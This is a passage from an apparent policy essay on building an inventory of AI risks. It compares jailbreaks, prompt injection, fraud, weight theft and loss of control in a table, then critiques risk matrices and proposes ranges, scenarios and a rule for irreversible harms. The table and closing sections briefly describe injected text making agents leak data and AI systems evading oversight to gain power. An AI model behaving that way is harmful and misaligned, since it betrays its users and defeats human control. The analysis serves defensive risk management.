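| Assets and people exposed | The safeguards, and anyone the answer helps to harm | Company data, staff and customers | Savings, and people's trust in calls and messages | The weights, and victims of later misuse | Possibly everyone |
| Route to harm | Prompt, forbidden answer, harmful act | Hidden text, agent obeys, data leaves | Fake voice or persona, trust, payment | Break-in, copying, removal of safeguards, misuse | Evasion of oversight, growing power, failed attempts to stop it |
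| Range of severity | No harm, up to help with a mass-casualty weapon | A bad summary, up to theft of a company's records | One small payment, up to thousands of victims | Commercial loss, up to mass-casualty misuse | A contained break-in, up to extinction |
| Reversibility | The developer can block the prompt but not recall the answer | Staff can change passwords but not recall leaked data | Victims sometimes recover money | Nobody can recall the copies | Perhaps none in the extreme case |
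| Likelihood and its basis | 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt, from a competition | 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt, from a competition | Certain to continue; AI's contribution unknown | No reliable rate; judgement | No agreed figure; median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% and 3% |
| Grade of evidence | Many incidents; judgement for the worst case | Many tests, a few incidents | Many incidents | A few leaks; judgement for the worst case | Tests and a few incidents for early steps; judgement for the last |
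| Safeguards and their tests | Refusal training and classifiers; paid attackers | Filters, limited permissions, separate planning; automated attacks | Account bans, bank checks, safe words; few published tests | Few copies, restricted access; hard to test against top spies | Alignment training, monitoring, shutdown; outside reviews found gaps |
| Links | Fraud, cyberattacks, weapons | Software flaws, data theft | Jailbreaks, fake images | Cyberattacks, weapons | Cheating, poisoning, cyberattacks |
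| Owner | Model developer | Company that uses the agent | Financial regulator | Developer's head of security | Developer's chief executive, answerable to a regulator |
| Trigger for review | New model or published universal jailbreak | New tool or permission | Sudden rise in losses | Any break-in at the company, or a more capable model | Any unauthorised access by an agent, or a major gain in ability |

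The likelihood row can't be sorted from highest to lowest because two of its entries are rates per attempt, one is a near-certainty, one has no reliable figure and one is a forecast about the rest of the century. Someone who wanted a simple ranking might be tempted to replace them all with ratings from 1 to 5.

### Why multiplying ratings goes wrong

Many organisations rate likelihood and severity on such a scale, multiply the two ratings and rank risks by the result. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why the multiplication is invalid. The ratings only put risks in order, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the numbers is as meaningless as multiplying the words they stand for, such as "high" and "moderate".

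The UK Government plots its ratings on a grid, but its bands from 2023 can show what happens when someone multiplies them.

| Rating | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

Here are three invented risks, rated with those bands:

| Risk | Likelihood (rating) | Deaths (rating) | Product of ratings | Expected deaths |
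|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% (5) | 50 (3) | 15 | 15 |
| B | 0.5% (2) | 2,000 (5) | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0.5% (2) | 1,000,000 (5) | 10 | 5,000 |

Multiplying the ratings puts risk A first, although risk C has more than 300 times as many expected deaths. It also gives B and C the same score, although C would kill 500 times as many people. Adding the ratings would make more sense, because each step on these scales represents a roughly fivefold increase, so adding ratings is like multiplying the underlying quantities. But A would still come first, with 8 against 7, because the top band for deaths has no upper limit.

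*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known critique of such ratings. A risk matrix is a grid that turns a likelihood rating and a severity rating into a priority, such as "high" or "medium". Cox found that a typical matrix clearly and correctly shows which of two risks is larger for only a small share of random pairs, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the first gets medium priority because an ounce is a "negligible" hazard, while the second gets high priority. Over a week, the first leak spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

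A matrix can even do worse than random guessing if the more likely risks are also the less severe ones. Suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and that anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk gets medium priority if one of its two ratings is high and low priority if neither is. Now suppose that the risks all follow this pattern:

severity = 0.75 − likelihood

On this line, a risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 gets medium priority, and its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 gets low priority, but its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. Every medium-priority risk on the line has a smaller expected loss than every low-priority one. A manager who always dealt with medium-priority risks first would therefore get every such comparison wrong, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

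More severe AI risks tend to be less frequent. Small frauds are common, while the most extreme outcomes are rare or have never happened, so a 1-to-5 risk matrix is an especially poor way to compare them.

Matrices still have some uses. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends them, says they can produce timely results in a workshop and display complex information clearly. A group could reasonably use one to start a discussion or find disagreements, as long as nobody used the scores to divide a budget.

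### Ranges, scenarios and a rule for irreversible harm

Krisper recommends estimating a range for each quantity and calculating with the ranges. For example, suppose a fraud will reach between 1,000 and 10,000 victims, who will lose an average of between $1,000 and $10,000 each. The total loss is then between $1 million and $100 million. A computer can estimate the chances of different losses by picking a random value from each range, multiplying the two values, and repeating this thousands of times. If the two quantities are independent and every doubling within a range is equally likely to contain the true value, the loss has an even chance of exceeding $10 million and about a 4.5% chance of exceeding $50 million. The owner can compare these chances with the losses it is willing to accept.

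This method works well for fraud, because banks have records from which to estimate the ranges. It is poorly suited to loss of control, where the harm could be anything from one break-in to extinction and nobody has measured how often it happens. The result would mostly be the analyst's guesses, made to look more rigorous. Krisper also accepts that numerical methods can't easily reveal a missing factor, and that years may pass before anyone learns whether an estimate was right.

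Scenario models suit risks with little data. Chin divides each route into a hazard, an event and a consequence, then maps the steps between them. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A map like this helps people find places to intervene, even if they can't estimate the probability of any step. But it can't rank risks by itself, and a detailed story can seem more likely than it is.

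An inventory therefore needs different methods for different entries: ranges for harms with good records, and scenarios for attacks and chains that have few precedents. Irreversible catastrophes need a further rule, because a low or uncertain probability could put them at the bottom of any ranking. An entry should come under this rule, whatever its score, if it meets three conditions:

- the harm would affect a whole society or more;
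- nobody could undo it;
- someone has described a specific route to it, and outside reviewers have found no step that is clearly impossible.

The third condition is needed because people can imagine almost anything leading to extinction. A leaked inbox would fail the first condition, even though the leak is permanent. Loss of control would meet all three. Stealing a model's weights would meet them only if the stolen model could help cause harm on that scale.

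The owner of an entry under this rule would have to take certain precautions before deployment. Besides the tests and shutdown options mentioned earlier, the World Internet Conference recommends setting thresholds in advance and keeping ways for people to take over, reduce the system's functions or return to an earlier version. The owner should also name the earliest warning sign that would stop the project. These are minimum precautions and don't entitle the entry to unlimited funding, so a tiny chance of a vast loss doesn't outweigh everything else. Reviewers would still disagree about which routes are credible.

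### Objections to a single list

The inventory should be a single list with a common format, so that people can follow a chain from a stolen model to a cyberattack. Separate lists are how the theft in the hospital case was left out. Critics might say that a fake sexual image, a stolen file and the end of humanity have little in common, and that putting them in neighbouring rows could suggest that they are comparable. This is a good reason to leave out an overall score, but entries can still share a format without being rated on the same scale.

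Numbers in an inventory can also look more exact than they are. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030, without new precautions, was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The researchers warn against this reading because they never asked for the combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. They describe the figures as expert belief, not measured frequencies. Their definition of a catastrophe covered different kinds of events, including more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Treating those two thresholds as equal values a life at only $100,000. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds might not be equivalent, and the experts may have pictured different kinds of harm.

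An inventory can reduce this problem by giving a range, a definition and a basis for every figure, and by allowing "unknown" as an answer. A range can still be as much of a guess as a single number, but written guesses are easier to challenge than the unstated ones people would otherwise use to set priorities.

Length is a more practical worry. With 28 entries and 12 fields each, the inventory has 336 cells to keep up to date, and each new attack could add another row. One way to limit this is to follow the UK Government's 2023 register, which adds a separate scenario for a risk only if the impact would be substantially different or the scenario would need significantly different planning. By this rule, a new wording for a jailbreak wouldn't get its own entry, but a jailbreak that worked through a new kind of tool might. Most readers would need only a one-page summary and the entries they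 own. If the owners still couldn't keep up, a shorter, current inventory would be better than a complete but outdated one.

The most serious objection is that speculative entries could draw money and attention away from proven harms, because extinction will always look worse than fraud in the severity row. The evidence grades would show which entries are speculative, but a frightened official could ignore them. A government could instead set aside separate budgets for harms with many recorded victims and for precautions against irreversible risks. It would still have to decide the size of each budget, which the inventory can't determine.

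Risks with many recorded incidents can also crowd out risks with few. An inventory that ranked entries by recorded incidents would put loss of control near the bottom until it was too late to do anything about it.
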